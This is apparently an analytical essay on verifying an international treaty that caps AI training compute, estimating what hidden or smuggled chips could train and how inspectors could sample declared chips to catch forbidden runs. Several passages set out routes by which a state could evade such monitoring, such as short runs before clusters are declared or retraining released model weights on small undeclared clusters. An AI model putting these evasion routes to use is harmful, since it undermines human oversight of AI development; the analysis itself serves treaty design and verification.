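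A state could hide more than smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that about two-thirds of China's AI computing power was bought legally or made at home, and a government preparing to cheat could divert some of that too. It could also use its police and intelligence services to protect the programme, whereas many smugglers are small traders who fill orders for a few hundred chips.

Smuggled chips would be a convenient start for a hidden stock, because their sales records are already false. If a state tried to hide all its smuggled chips and no others, inspectors would have to find a quarter of them under Epoch's median estimate, or more than two-thirds under its upper estimate, to reduce the hidden stock to 500,000, the top of the MIRI range.

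### From chips to FLOP

The largest training run of known size in 2026 produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It used almost 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Bhatia (2026) in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*. That is about twice as much as the run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI had previously listed as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table shows what hidden chips could do if none of them broke and they ran at 40 per cent utilisation, which gives 1.25 × 10²² FLOP per H100 per year.

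| Hidden H100-equivalents | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 9.6 months |
| 500,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 2 months |

The number of chips is more uncertain than the run length, since the MIRI range spans a factor of 50 and these run lengths span a factor of six. No plausible run on 10,000 chips matches GPT-6 Astra, while even a short run on 500,000 exceeds it. In the middle of the range, the result depends on run length. A run on 100,000 chips falls well short of GPT-6 Astra after six months but passes it after ten.

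OpenAI used a larger cluster than that. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, the model trained on about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which equal roughly 230,000 H100s at 16-bit speeds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have taken about four months. It would have taken two months with 8-bit numbers, or eight months at half the utilisation, so four months is only a rough estimate.

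The bottom row of the table is probably too high for a real covert programme. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. If so, a state hiding 500,000 would need to spread them across more than fifty sites, and training one model across all of those sites would lower utilisation.

How threatening these runs are depends on how large everyone else's runs are. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest open run in three years would be more than 30 times the size of a three-year run on 100,000 hidden chips. If an agreement had stopped large runs when GPT-6 Astra was the largest, the hidden run would be almost four times the size of any other.

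A longer run also adds less capability than its FLOP total suggests, because it starts with older methods. A three-year run performs three times as many operations as a one-year run that uses the same chips and ends on the same day, but it starts two years earlier. If methods improve 3x a year and neither run can update its method, the longer run has only a third of the effective compute of the shorter one. If methods improve 1.3x a year, it has 1.8 times as much.

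### The 16-chip limit

The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP depends on restricting chips. States would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspectors, and submit an updated register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Smaller clusters could stay unmonitored as long as nobody linked them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected.

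At 40 per cent utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take five years to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the speed. Inspectors should plan for two years, because the draft counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The table shows how much of the cap 16 chips could use over three run lengths: the best run length on a fixed stock of chips when methods improve 3x a year, the two years above, and the best run length when methods improve 1.3x a year.

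| Run length | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9 months | 18% of the cap | 45% of the cap |
| 2 years | 40% | 100% |
| 3.8 years | 76% | 190% |

An unmonitored cluster of legal size will reach less than half the cap if runs longer than a year are not worthwhile. But if slow research makes a run of almost four years worthwhile, the same cluster could reach nearly twice the cap without breaking the limit on chips.

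Even so, the treaty is safer with slow research. Scher and colleagues point out that if methods kept improving 3x a year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to prevent the same capabilities. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to five after a year and to fewer than two after two years. The cap also leaves some margin, because Scher and colleagues set it below the size of the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3, at a level they do not expect to be dangerous with current methods.

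The draft has a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. Limits on how long a run is worthwhile don't help enforce this cap, because sixteen H100s could reach it in six months with 16-bit numbers, or in about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. They count between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers have released the weights of many of them. A small group could therefore train one of the released models past the cap on a cluster that it never had to declare.

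A state willing to hide chips could exceed the main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP even more easily. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 80 H100s would reach it in a year and 27 would reach it in three. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 chips, and think it may be quite difficult to find one with fewer than 100. With 10,000 hidden chips, the programme would pass the cap in three days, and a longer run would matter only because it would take the programme further beyond the cap.

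### Sampling the declared chips

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software save a copy of the model weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days, and record a digital fingerprint of the copy. The owner keeps a full record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and ask for the training record that matches each fingerprint. Finding one chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to expose that run.

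The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part. Suppose that a state owns N chips, each performing a FLOP per day, and that a forbidden run of C FLOP lasts L days. The run needs at least C / (aL) chips. If inspectors come every m days and each chip saves f copies a day, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part and has a saved copy is

q = C / (a × L × N) × (1 − e^(−fm))

To catch the run with probability p within m days of its end, inspectors must check this many chips on each visit:

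s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) × m / L

A longer run uses fewer chips, so each check is less likely to find one of them, but inspectors make more visits before the run ends. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and L cancels out:

s ≈ −ln(1 − p) × a × N × m / (C × (1 − e^(−fm)))

The number of checks therefore depends on the size of the run and hardly at all on its length. Shavit tested this by stretching runs to as much as 100 times their original length and found that the chance of detection fell by less than 5 per cent, so a state can't escape this kind of inspection by training slowly on a few chips.

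Inspectors would need to make 771 checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching an owner of 100,000 H100s within 30 days of the end of a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. For a run the size of GPT-3's (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP), they would need 24,300 checks, equal to almost a quarter of the owner's chips. By the same formula, they would need about 7,600 for a run at the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures assume the chips run at full speed. The 90 per cent chance also applies only to runs that reach twice the stated size, because copies saved before a run passes the limit can't prove a violation. To cover every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to double the number of checks.

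Shavit estimated in 2023 that watching for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide would take about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take ten times as many. The plan also needs a reliable way to recognise fake training records, which Shavit leaves as an open problem.

### Short runs and long runs

Run length barely changes the chance that inspectors detect a run of a given size, but it does determine whether they detect it in time. A state with 100,000 declared H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Monthly sampling might expose the run afterwards, but by then the state could have copied the weights somewhere inspectors would never find them. To stop short runs, inspectors must either monitor large clusters continuously or have them switched off.

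The start of an agreement is especially risky for this reason. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to declare their clusters. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok-3's training used.

Slower runs on declared chips give inspectors many more chances to catch them. Suppose a state secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors check 64 chips a month. Once the run has passed the legal limit and every chip in it has since saved a copy, inspectors have a 47 per cent chance of catching it in any one month, 85 per cent over three months and more than 99.9 per cent over a year.

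These samples never include hidden chips. A longer run on hidden chips gives inspectors more time to find the site by satellite or through an informant, but it also lets the programme do more computation. Shavit acknowledges that inspectors can't rule out forbidden runs below a certain size if some chips are unmonitored. That size is the amount of computation the hidden chips could do in the longest plausible run. With 10,000 hidden chips, it is 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP if runs last up to a year and 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they last up to three years, however many declared chips inspectors check.

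### Which run length to assume

The 8.6-month limit is too short for hidden chips, because a hidden stock doesn't grow or improve. If training methods keep improving 3x a year, a verifier could reasonably assume that the longest worthwhile run is one year. But an agreement like the MIRI draft would restrict research. If that slowed progress to 1.3x a year, the longest worthwhile run would be more than three years, even with some chips failing.

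Under any agreement that slows research substantially, a cautious verifier should therefore assume a training run of about three years, or the whole time the chips have been missing if that is shorter. If methods stopped improving altogether, or if a programme trains one model in stages, the verifier should count all the time since the chips disappeared.

A verifier estimating what hidden chips could train should not assume a shorter run just because inspectors expect to catch longer ones. The estimate is meant to cover what a state could do if the inspectors failed, and a state that goes ahead with a secret run has probably judged its risk of discovery to be low.

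Assuming that training runs can last longer makes the inspectors' job harder. To be sure that nobody could secretly repeat a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could lose track of no more than 80,000 H100-equivalents if runs lasted up to a year, or 27,000 if runs lasted up to three years.
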